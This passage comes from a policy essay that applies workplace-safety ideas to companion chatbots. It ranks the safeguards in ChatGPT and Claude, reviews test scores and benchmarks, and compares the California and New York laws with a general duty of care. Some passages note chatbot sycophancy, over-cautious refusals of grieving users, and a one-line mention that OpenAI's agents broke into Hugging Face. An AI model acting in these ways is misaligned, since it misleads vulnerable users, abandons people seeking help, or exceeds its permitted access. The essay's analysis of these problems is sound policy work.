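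Fines don't solve the problem either, because a regulator generally can't claim a share of the assets for a criminal fine in an Australian liquidation. Notices are more useful, because a company can obey an order to disable a feature even if it can't pay a penalty. Work that needs staff, such as reading flagged conversations, is much harder to get from a company that is cutting jobs.

Under a law like Australia's, the buyer would owe users its own duty from the day it took over, whatever the court had done with the old claims. But it could easily start out knowing less than the previous owner did. The opening contract required the buyer to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. A law could require the seller to hand over its incident records, test results and any outstanding notices, and the buyer to assess the risks before reopening the service to anyone the old company had flagged.

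## Safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude, ranked by the hierarchy of controls

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do much more for users at risk than Character.AI did in its first years. Both train their models to respond better to people who are suicidal, deluded or becoming dependent, and add filters, helpline referrals and other measures around the models. Training changes the product itself, so it is a stronger control than a warning. But it sometimes fails, especially in long conversations, and each company largely decides for itself how much failure to accept.

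### What the companies want their models to do

In its public *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave, mostly through direct instructions ranked by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules. OpenAI's other rules rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, users' requests, and guidelines that the model may drop if the context suggests it should.

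On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That is close to an employer's duty to look for foreseeable hazards.

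The new text also addresses flattery. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI says its models should instead consider how users might feel after thinking again. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should leave the decision to them. This advice is sensible for angry emails but less helpful for a man with psychosis, because his illness may prevent him from thinking again. OpenAI therefore needs separate policies for users like him.

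Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice, but regrets that OpenAI treated references to kindness and loving humanity as matters of style and removed them. They could matter a lot to a lonely user, although users might also become attached more easily to a warmer model.

Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution it published in January 2026, relies more on describing good character than on rules. Claude should be engaging in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares whether the user has other people to turn to. Businesses that build on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but Claude should still direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk.

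Neither document protects anyone unless the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says OpenAI made the same admission about the new version. The University of Birmingham's stress policy had the same weakness.

Developers can also override many of the Model Spec's defaults, so a companion app built on an OpenAI model could flatter its users more than ChatGPT does. Under a workplace-style duty, the app's deployer would be responsible for that choice, and OpenAI might share responsibility for whatever it could still control.

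### What happens when a teenager is in danger

Suppose a 16-year-old has spent two hours telling ChatGPT about a friend who dropped her. Just after midnight she writes that nobody would notice if she were gone.

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October 2025 update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added new training for conversations with users under 18. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, Astra should refuse romantic role-play with teenagers and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It should also encourage teenagers who seem to need help to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor.

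The stricter rules apply only if OpenAI knows or predicts that she is under 18, and she may have lied about her age. In January 2026, OpenAI began widely introducing age prediction, which estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed and when its owner uses it. Adults can prove their age if the system mistakes them for teenagers, but the opposite error is harder to find because a teenager has no reason to complain about it.

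Classifiers, separate models that look for signs of danger, provide another check. They can detect something the main model handles badly, but can miss a user who never says anything explicit. OpenAI also uses a system called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. If the girl mentioned a stock of pills on Monday, that could affect how ChatGPT interprets a vague remark on Thursday.

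Once the system detects the danger, it can move the conversation to a different model. The October 2025 update sent sensitive exchanges to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added prompts to take a break, according to dig.watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. The girl could dismiss the prompt and keep chatting, and she would have to call the hotline herself.

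Her parents may be able to help if they have linked their account to hers. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let them block ChatGPT at certain hours or switch off its memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification. An alert could bring someone to her in person, which no change to the model can do. But the parents may be asleep, and some teenagers are afraid of their parents. The review also means that a stranger may read part of a very private conversation.

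Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use Claude's consumer app. Since late 2025 it has used a classifier to check for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the classifier detects any, the user sees a banner with crisis resources.

Some Claude models can also end a conversation. Anthropic introduced this feature in August 2025 for rare cases of persistent abuse, mainly because it was unsure whether Claude's welfare matters. It told Claude not to use the feature when users might be at risk of harming themselves or others. That exception is reasonable, but it means the feature does little for the users a safety regulator would worry about most.

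### Test scores that fell before a launch

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that its October 2025 scores improved, with another language model doing the grading. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on difficult conversations involving possible psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for unhealthy emotional reliance.

Those tests were new, and OpenAI had built them around the problems it was trying to fix. They also judged only one reply in a fixed conversation. In newer tests, a simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes, so a conversation can gradually go wrong. OpenAI makes the simulated users difficult and judges every reply, not just the last.

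OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results for two models that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026. The table compares them with the previous default model by the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Simulated long conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
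| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

The rate of bad replies on self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9% for Sol. OpenAI called the change statistically significant but launched the model anyway. It had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed.

This is uncomfortably similar to the GPT-4o launch, when good results from real users outweighed the testers' concerns. One important difference is that in August OpenAI looked for harmful replies to real users, whereas in 2025 it had relied partly on whether users liked the model. Even so, a short trial could miss the problem. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, only about one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thinking, and few of those would come from conversations as difficult as the simulated ones.

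A safety inspector would ask why OpenAI couldn't keep the June version for conversations about self-harm while it investigated. It already had a way to send sensitive exchanges to another model. There may be a good technical reason, but the company's report doesn't give one.

Results for teenagers were better. In difficult conversations about self-harm, 98.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies met the standard for under-18s. For eating disorders the figure was 80.8%, up from 63.5% for the June model. Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance, slightly below the June model, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The following month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Sol in all six of OpenAI's categories for under-18s, and that it was better at recognising self-harm risk that becomes apparent only across several messages.

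The August report includes no score for sycophancy, although OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback to test for it. The company may still run those tests privately, but a regulator couldn't tell from the published results whether the problem that caused the rollback had returned.

The percentage of acceptable replies can also make a model look safer than it would seem to someone using it for an hour. If 96.7% of replies are acceptable and failures occur independently, about half of all 20-reply conversations will contain at least one bad reply. If 90.1% are acceptable, almost nine in ten will. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real proportions would be lower. Still, the way failures add up over a conversation helps explain why Liao and colleagues found harmful behaviour in nearly half of their simulated crisis conversations with GPT-5.5, one of the safest products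 they tested.

Anthropic's results show a similar problem with long conversations. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It did so 86% of the time in longer test conversations, and 70% of the time when it took over real conversations that older models had begun, sometimes badly. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 36% on that test, so training had helped a great deal. Anthropic has since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

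### What an independent benchmark finds

Tests by outsiders matter because OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own policies and then grade themselves against them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different standard, the Social AI Design Code. Its three principles are that chatbots should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and avoid prolonging conversations for their own sake.

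The researchers turned the code into nine requirements checkable in a single reply. For example, a chatbot breaks one if it claims to have had a childhood or praises a user who didn't ask for praise. They selected messages from a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations and rewrote others to make violations more likely, which gave them 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks. They published these in May 2026 and later added newer models, bringing the total to 26. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the replies. Because Anthropic makes that model, they also tried OpenAI and Google models as judges, and the ranking hardly changed.

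GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of the checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. xAI's Grok-4.7 did best, failing 13.8%. But Astra's replies to 40.7% of the messages broke at least one requirement. That looks much worse than OpenAI's scores of around 96% on emotional reliance, even allowing for those being for an earlier model.

Both results can be right because they use different standards. OpenAI counts replies that its policies prohibit. Huang and colleagues also count mild flattery and a chatbot that writes "we" as if it were human. They included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter these behaviours. They describe a violation as behaviour that previous research links to risk, not as proof of harm.

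The most important disagreement is over what a chatbot should do when users treat it as a person. The design code calls for a reminder that it is an AI, which Astra failed to give in 58.9% of the relevant checks. A kind, sensible reply to a lonely man could easily satisfy OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance and still fail this check. The researchers' standard isn't obviously better, because a reminder might prevent a false belief about the chatbot but could also hurt someone who already knows he is talking to an AI. A regulator would have to decide which behaviour it wanted before relying on either score.

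One good score isn't enough to show that a chatbot is safe. Grok-4.7 came first on this benchmark, but Liao and colleagues put the earlier Grok 4.3 in their worst group for conversations with suicidal users. Part of the difference may be that xAI improved the model, but the tests also measure different things. A chatbot could be honest about being an AI and still give terrible replies to a user in crisis.

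To test longer conversations, Huang and colleagues used 229 real exchanges in which the first reply was fine but a later one was not. Failure rates rose to 24.0% for Astra and 20.1% for Grok-4.7, partly because each check now covered several replies. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth in the opening-message ranking to fourteenth, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech more. The exchanges had at most five turns, far fewer than a dependent user might have in one evening.

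The researchers have kept the longer conversations secret so that companies can't train their models on them. Astra and Grok-4.7 did best on both the public and secret tests, so they had not simply learned the published questions. A regulator should also keep some of its test conversations secret, since companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to prepare for them.

### Ranking the safeguards

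The table starts with measures that keep the hazard away from users and ends with advice to them. The middle group follows Victoria's rule that the most effective measures come first.

| Rank | Measure | Type of control | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding back or withdrawing a model that fails a test (ChatGPT) | Elimination | Users never meet that version's faults, or stop meeting them. OpenAI did this in April 2025 but not in August 2026. |
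| 2 | Excluding under-18s (Claude) | Isolation | It prevents all exposure for the minors whom Anthropic identifies, and does nothing for adults. |
| 3 | Training on crisis conversations and against flattery (both) | Redesign | It affects every reply and asks nothing of the user, but it sometimes fails. |
| 4 | Rerouting to a safer model (ChatGPT) | Substitution | A better model takes over, but only after the system notices the danger. |
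| 5 | Age prediction (ChatGPT) | Isolation | It keeps teenagers away from some adult behaviour, but depends on a guess and on how well the stricter rules work. |
| 6 | Classifiers and safety context (both use classifiers) | Engineering | They can catch what the main model misses. Their value depends on what happens next, which may only be a banner. |
| 7 | Ending a conversation (Claude) | Engineering | It stops the exposure, but Claude is not supposed to use it with people at risk. |
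| 8 | Parental controls (ChatGPT) | Administrative | Blocked hours do limit use, but a parent has to set them up. |
| 9 | Alert to a parent (ChatGPT) | Administrative | It can bring real help, but only once a teenager is already in danger. |
| 10 | Break reminder (ChatGPT) | Warning | The user can dismiss it, and a dependent user probably will. |
| 11 | Crisis referral (both) | Information | The chatbot stays the same, and a person in crisis has to make the call. |

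A low-ranked measure can still be useful. A helpline number costs almost nothing to display and may save someone's life. Relying on it becomes a problem when the company does so instead of fixing the chatbot's replies.

### Is training a model a design control?

Training's third place in the table is the most debatable ranking. An AI company could argue that training changes how the product works, much as a manufacturer might redesign a saw so that it stops when it touches skin. A sceptic would answer that training amounts to instructing a worker, which safety law ranks low because people forget instructions. The company describes good behaviour, rewards it and hopes that the model will produce it in a difficult conversation.

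The sceptic has some good evidence. The Model Spec is written largely as instructions, and OpenAI admits that its models don't always follow them. The safeguards that training provides can also weaken unintentionally when a model is updated, whereas a guard on a saw doesn't usually loosen because the manufacturer has improved the motor. An update that made ChatGPT more capable also made GPT-5.6 Sol worse at handling simulated conversations about self-harm. In Huang and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes overall than the previous version, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 percentage points higher.

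However, instructions such as warnings rank so low because they rely on the person in danger to protect herself, which the comparison with a worker overlooks. A user doesn't have to do anything to benefit from a chatbot's training, so she benefits even if she is too distressed to think clearly. Training a chatbot is closer to training the supervisors in the air force case than to sending the technician on a resilience course.

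Ordinary safety devices also fail, and IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades some of them by how often they fail when needed. A device in the lowest grade may fail up to one time in ten, and one in the next grade up to one in a hundred. Sol's 9.9% failure rate on self-harm would only just reach the lowest grade. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations and tested the model without its other safeguards. But it suggests that asking how often training fails, and for whom, is more useful than asking whether training counts as design.

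The second half of that question matters because a model's failures aren't random. They may be concentrated among people who talk for hours or describe their delusions calmly, which an average score would hide. Giving the model more time to reason won't necessarily reduce these failures. When Huang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer, its failure rate stayed at about 31%.

Training should therefore count as a design control, but only to the extent that recent tests show it works. The company should repeat those tests after every update and use a separate safeguard wherever a single failure could be fatal. A change to the system prompt, such as OpenAI's stopgap for GPT-4o, deserves less credit because it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

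Victoria's limits on training concern training for people. If a legislator carelessly copied them into a chatbot law, they could also be read to cover training a model, and a company could then be in breach for relying on its best safeguard.

### What safety law would still require

OpenAI already follows much of the workplace risk-management cycle, and does more than many employers do about stress. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a process of defining a problem, measuring it, checking the approach with outside experts, reducing the risk and measuring again. The company also tests new models before launch and publishes unflattering results, including the fall in the self-harm score that it disclosed in its August report.

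The main gap is that no one outside the company can check or overrule it. System cards are public summaries, and OpenAI decides what goes into them. A regulator would want the full risk assessment, including which groups of users failed the tests, what alternatives the company considered and why it accepted the remaining risk. Victoria chose not to require this of every employer, but a chatbot regulator would depend much more on documents.

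OpenAI has a stricter system for other dangers. Its Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets thresholds for these risks, writes an internal report on its safeguards and has an advisory group review the report before the company's leaders decide whether to launch. The framework doesn't cover users' mental health, so a model can get worse at responding to suicidal people without triggering the same process. Adding mental health would be an obvious step, and OpenAI could hardly call it impracticable when it already runs this process for other risks.

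The same contrast appears after incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused internal work that didn't yet comply. It has also changed ChatGPT since the deaths that led to lawsuits. But there is no public rule on when a user's death or serious injury must lead to a review, who conducts it or what they publish. Under Victoria's regulations, a single credible report of psychological injury would trigger a review.

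Outside checks are uneven too. OpenAI had several organisations attack GPT-6 Astra's biological and cyber safeguards, some with access to information that ordinary users never see. Independent researchers studying emotional dependence usually have to test the public product or the bare model, so they can't see how often a classifier misses someone or what happens after it flags someone. An auditor with access to both could measure the whole system, including the referral and the parent's alert, within strict privacy limits.

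Finally, somebody should be personally responsible. Australia's model safety law requires a company's senior officers to exercise due diligence, which includes learning about the company's hazards and checking that it has the resources to control them. Prosecutors can charge officers who fail to do this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly named an executive with a comparable legal duty to chatbot users. If an executive had held such a duty in August 2026, they would have had to sign off on a model whose self-harm score had just fallen, and could later have had to explain the decision in court.

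## California's and New York's companion chatbot laws: fixed rules instead of a general duty

Most of the safeguards in ChatGPT and Claude are voluntary. New York and California have made a few such measures compulsory for companion chatbots, New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Each state wrote a short list of things a company must do, mainly telling users that the chatbot isn't human and referring suicidal users to a helpline, rather than imposing a general duty to keep users safe. These rules are fairly easy to enforce, but they do almost nothing for an adult who is becoming dependent. In September 2026 California added much stricter rules for children, which have more in common with workplace safety law.

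### Which chatbots count as companions

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

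New York's definition depends more on how the product is designed. *Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A product apparently has to do all three, so a company could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions and argue that the law no longer applied, although users might be just as attached to it.

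The two laws may also treat ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used, differently. New York excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, whereas California excludes only systems used solely for such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT and that New York's might not. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also considers that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companions.

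Some ordinary business bots are hard to classify too. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the example of a virtual concierge that a hotel hopes guests will enjoy talking to. A bot that only changes bookings is clearly excluded, but one that remembers a guest's divorce and asks about it on her next visit might not be.

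### Reminders, referrals and who can sue

New York requires a notice to users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), this notice is required when a user starts talking to the companion, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the user continues. For adults, California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

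SB 243 gives more protection to users who the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Requiring actual knowledge is a weakness, because a company that never checks ages has fewer obligations than one that does. Workplace safety law avoids this problem by also counting what a business ought reasonably to know.

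Character.AI's users spent about two hours a day on the app, so an average user would never have seen a reminder that appears after three hours. Fraser and colleagues consider these notices worthwhile because they are inexpensive, but point out that people can know a chatbot is artificial and still respond to it emotionally.

Both states require a plan for suicidal users. In California, a company can't let its companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referral to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral. A court could decide that reasonable efforts involve more than a helpline number, but a referral is the only response that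 both laws specify, and a safety inspector would rank it among the weakest controls.

From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret because a company whose detector misses most suicidal users will report few referrals. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and to undergo independent audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators dropped both requirements. New York's law doesn't require any reports.

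California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or US$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) lets only the attorney general sue, although Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both laws. She can seek a court order before a violation happens, much as a safety inspector can act before an injury. She can also seek penalties of up to US$15,000 a day, so a violation lasting a year could cost about US$5.5 million. That is slightly more than Character.AI's revenue in its best month of 2025 but very little for OpenAI.

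### Adam's Law: California's stricter rules for children

California nearly adopted a much broader rule for children in 2025. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The standard would have been hard to meet, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone talks to it for long enough. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with its own rules, but dropped it after other child-safety groups objected.

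Newsom signed the compromise bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

Companies must either use information from users' phones or app stores to find out their ages, or treat everyone as a child. From July 2027, a company that admits under-18s must limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day. It must also turn off push notifications and most memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

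The law also restricts how a companion may treat a child. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from:

- simulating romantic interest or claiming to have emotions;
- discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a problem;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

These rules address dependence directly, which SB 243 did not. Some involve trade-offs. OpenAI, for example, told Newsom that memory helps ChatGPT recognise concerning patterns over time. To allow for this, the law exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a company could keep a record that a girl had mentioned pills while deleting her dog's name.

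When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires the company either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly to a helpline. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but they can choose the helpline instead. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The records would help an investigator, but the company doesn't have to report the death to any regulator.

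Adam's Law is most like workplace safety law in what it requires before a launch. The company must assess the risks to children from each new or substantially modified companion, then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029, every two years after that, and before the release of any update that the company has assessed as riskier for children.

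But there are important gaps. The duty to reduce risks covers only those "identified in the risk assessment", so a company has a reason not to look hard for risks. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and would affect "a reasonable child". A company could argue that this excludes a child who was harmed because he was unusually vulnerable, whereas employers are supposed to consider the workers at greatest risk. Until 2032, the audits apply only to companies with at least US$500 million in annual revenue. Character.AI would have been exempt, even though it had more than two million registered minors.

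Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect, but the replacements don't start until 1 July. Unless legislators fix this, children will have less specific protection for those six months than they have now.

| | New York | California's SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Anyone in the state who uses a companion for personal purposes | Users in California, with extra rules for known minors | Under-18s |
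| Hazards | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and mistaking the chatbot for a person | The same, plus sexual content for minors | Severe psychological harm and a long list of behaviours |
| Main controls | Notices, detection and referral | Notices, a suicide protocol and referral | Risk assessment and mitigation, time limits and restrictions on replies |
| What has to be proved | A violation, or that one is about to happen | A violation and a resulting injury | A violation, plus actual harm if a child sues |
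| Who enforces it | The attorney general | Injured people | Public prosecutors, and children or parents for some of the rules |

Other proposals also focus on children. New York legislators have considered a bill to ban companion features that are unsafe for minors, according to the New York State Senate. In October 2025, U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors altogether. SB 300, another California bill on companions, stalled in August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

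### An adult who becomes dependent

Suppose a 45-year-old man downloads a companion app in January, a few months after his divorce. At first he talks to it for 20 minutes an evening. By June he talks to it for five hours a night, has stopped visiting his sister and is often late for work. When he tries to say goodnight, the companion asks why he is leaving so soon. He knows it is a machine, and he has never thought about suicide.

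If he lives in California, the company can comply with SB 243 without doing anything for him. It doesn't have to tell him the companion is artificial, because he isn't misled. The break reminders are for minors. He never triggers the suicide protocol, so he won't appear in the annual report. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, according to BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025). That restriction might have helped him, but it isn't in the final law.

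In New York, he would see a notice when he started talking each evening and another if he was still talking three hours later. By June, he would see two notices a night, both telling him something he already knows. The law doesn't require the company to detect that his use has grown fifteenfold.

If he were 15, Adam's Law would stop him after an hour and require the company to take reasonable measures to keep the companion from complaining when he leaves. So fixed rules can deal with dependence, but California chose not to apply these to adults. There is a reasonable argument for that choice, since most adults would resent a two-hour limit on a legal hobby. But California could have given adults some of the other protections, such as the rule against discouraging breaks, without taking away any of their freedom.

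A company with a general duty would have to look for people like him in its records and work out which features were making the problem worse. It might remove the guilt-inducing replies, stop sending notifications late at night and train the companion to ask about his sister. It wouldn't necessarily have to limit the hours he spends on it.

Proving a breach would still be hard. The man might insist that these conversations are the best part of his day, and the research on companions and loneliness doesn't show that he is wrong. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that "dependency" is a controversial word here, because people don't usually use it for similar behaviour in human relationships. A prosecutor would do better to focus on a particular feature, such as how the chatbot replies to his goodbyes, than on how much time he spends chatting.

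### Fixed rules compared with a general duty

The main advantage of fixed rules is certainty. A company can quickly learn from New York's law when to show a notice. Under a general duty, it has to decide for itself what is reasonable and may find out years later that a court disagrees. But fixed rules often contain vague words too, which makes the difference smaller. For example, a company subject to Adam's Law will have to work out how much praise is disproportionate when a 13-year-old shows the chatbot a poem.

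Violations of fixed rules are also easier to prove in court. New York's attorney general could prove one with a recording of a three-hour conversation with no notice. She wouldn't need an expert to explain what other companies do. To prove that a company had breached a general duty, she would usually need test results, internal documents and evidence that a safer design was practicable. A private claim under SB 243 is harder to prove than the attorney general's, because the claimant must connect an injury to the violation. If the company displayed the right helpline number and the user died anyway, the company may not have violated the law.

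However, companies can more easily follow fixed rules without achieving their purpose. A three-hour notice could be small, bland and visible for only a second, although the attorney general could argue that such a notice isn't "clear and conspicuous". A company might also treat a short pause as the start of a new conversation and restart the three-hour count. A general duty makes these tricks less useful because an inspector can ask whether the control works. But companies can game a general duty too, by writing long assessments that change nothing, as some British employers have done with stress.

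The best argument for a general duty is that it can cover new harms. Legislators wrote the first two laws after teenagers had died, and the laws mainly address suicide. Neither mentions delusions, or grief when a companion changes or disappears. Even the flattery rule in Adam's Law could fail to cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a boy that his classmates are spying on him, since agreement isn't praise. The law's risk assessment should cover his case if the harm is severe and foreseeable. The assessment is the part of Adam's Law closest to a general duty, but children can't sue over it.

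States can update their rules, but slowly. California took 11 months to go from SB 243 to Adam's Law, and most of the new safeguards will start almost ten months after that. By comparison, the GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people in two days.

Fixed rules could be cheaper or more expensive for small companies than a general duty. A notice and a helpline link are cheap, while a two-person start-up might struggle to pay for the proper risk assessment a general duty would require. But American Innovators Network, an industry group, argued that Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the committee's analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the bill was too prescriptive. A general duty would let a small company choose a cheaper way to achieve the same protection, but the company might have to pay a lawyer to check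 that it was good enough.

California's legislators briefly tried to combine fixed rules with a general duty. During the summer of 2026, they added a duty to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor. CalMatters's (2026) summaries of successive drafts show that they later removed this duty, along with punitive damages. The bill passed the Assembly on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The summaries don't give a reason for the removal, though companies had a clear interest in avoiding an open-ended duty that children could have sued over.

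### The case for an open-ended duty of care

In their April 2026 paper, Fraser and colleagues sort companion chatbot rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" limit access or content, for example by keeping children out or preventing replies that encourage suicide. Relational measures address users' unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Accountability measures make companies show what they are doing, for example through risk assessments, complaints systems and reports to a regulator.

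Researchers compared New York's law and SB 243 with OpenAI's own policies and an Australian industry code for online services. None was strong in all three areas of access limits, accountability and relational measures. OpenAI had the best relational measures, but nobody could enforce them. Australia's code had strong access limits and accountability but few relational measures. The two American laws relied mostly on notices and helplines. Adam's Law, which came later, includes all three kinds of rule, but only for children.

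Fraser and colleagues argue that even a good mixture would not be enough. A company that controls someone's closest relationship has great power over them and can profit from their reliance. Many areas of law, including employment law, impose extra obligations on people who benefit from others' reliance. The paper therefore proposes a general duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules for known dangers would remain, but following them would not prove that a company had met its duty.

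One half of that duty, taking reasonable steps against harm, is close to what safety law already expects of employers. The other, acting in users' best interests, is more like the duty of a trustee or a lawyer, and could require a company to discourage its most profitable customers. Frei and Sparzynski, whose work Fraser and colleagues cite, also propose a duty to put users' interests first, because vulnerable users can legitimately expect it. But someone would have to decide what is best for a lonely adult who disagrees. A duty limited to reasonable precautions avoids much of that problem and would still cover the companion chatbot that objects when the divorced man says goodnight.

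European law has gaps that a general duty could fill. According to Fraser and colleagues, the EU's AI Act treated companions as low-risk products, subject only to basic transparency rules such as telling people they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Guilt-inducing replies might count as manipulation, but being agreeable and always available probably wouldn't. It also isn't clear that loneliness counts as a "social situation".

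The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software released after 9 December 2026, also allow claims for medically recognised psychological damage. But the divorced man might not have a diagnosis, and as with other claims for compensation, he could claim only after he had been harmed.

### Vagueness and over-caution

Companies would object that nobody can comply with a duty to be reasonable without knowing what it requires. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and discuss Britain, where the plan for a broad duty on online platforms ended as a set of fairly specific rules. Companies that follow those rules are protected from liability, which gives them certainty but brings back the weaknesses of fixed rules.

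Workplace codes of practice, which give detailed guidance but allow other ways to comply, offer a compromise between fixed rules and a general duty. A regulator could write a similar code for chatbots and update it when researchers found a new hazard. Following the code would count strongly in a company's favour, but wouldn't excuse it for ignoring a danger obvious from its own records. Companies would have less certainty than in Britain, but considerably more than under the general duty alone.

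The more worrying objection is that a general duty would make companies too cautious. Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she hasn't stopped crying since her mother's funeral. She isn't suicidal and wants to talk. A company worried about liability might have the chatbot give her a helpline number and end the conversation, even if talking would usually help. It has a strong incentive to do so because her family could show a court the transcript if the chatbot kept talking and said something harmful, while hardly anyone would know if she felt worse after being turned away.

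In principle, a safety duty also covers abandoning a distressed user, because that is a foreseeable way to harm her, but regulators would have to check for it deliberately. They could test how often a chatbot refuses to talk to people who are grieving or lonely, and publish that figure beside its rate of dangerous replies. Without such a test, a company could improve its safety score by refusing to help.

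Fixed rules create the same incentive. SB 243 requires companies to prevent content about suicide, and the easiest way to do that is to refuse to discuss the subject. Adam's Law forbids a companion to encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. A cautious company could apply that ban to almost any comforting reply, including one to a child who has nobody else to talk to. The law still allows companies to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A general duty could penalise a company whose chatbot is too cold as well as one whose chatbot is too warm, which neither state's rules currently do.

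## Australia's Digital Duty of Care: a workplace test applied to online services

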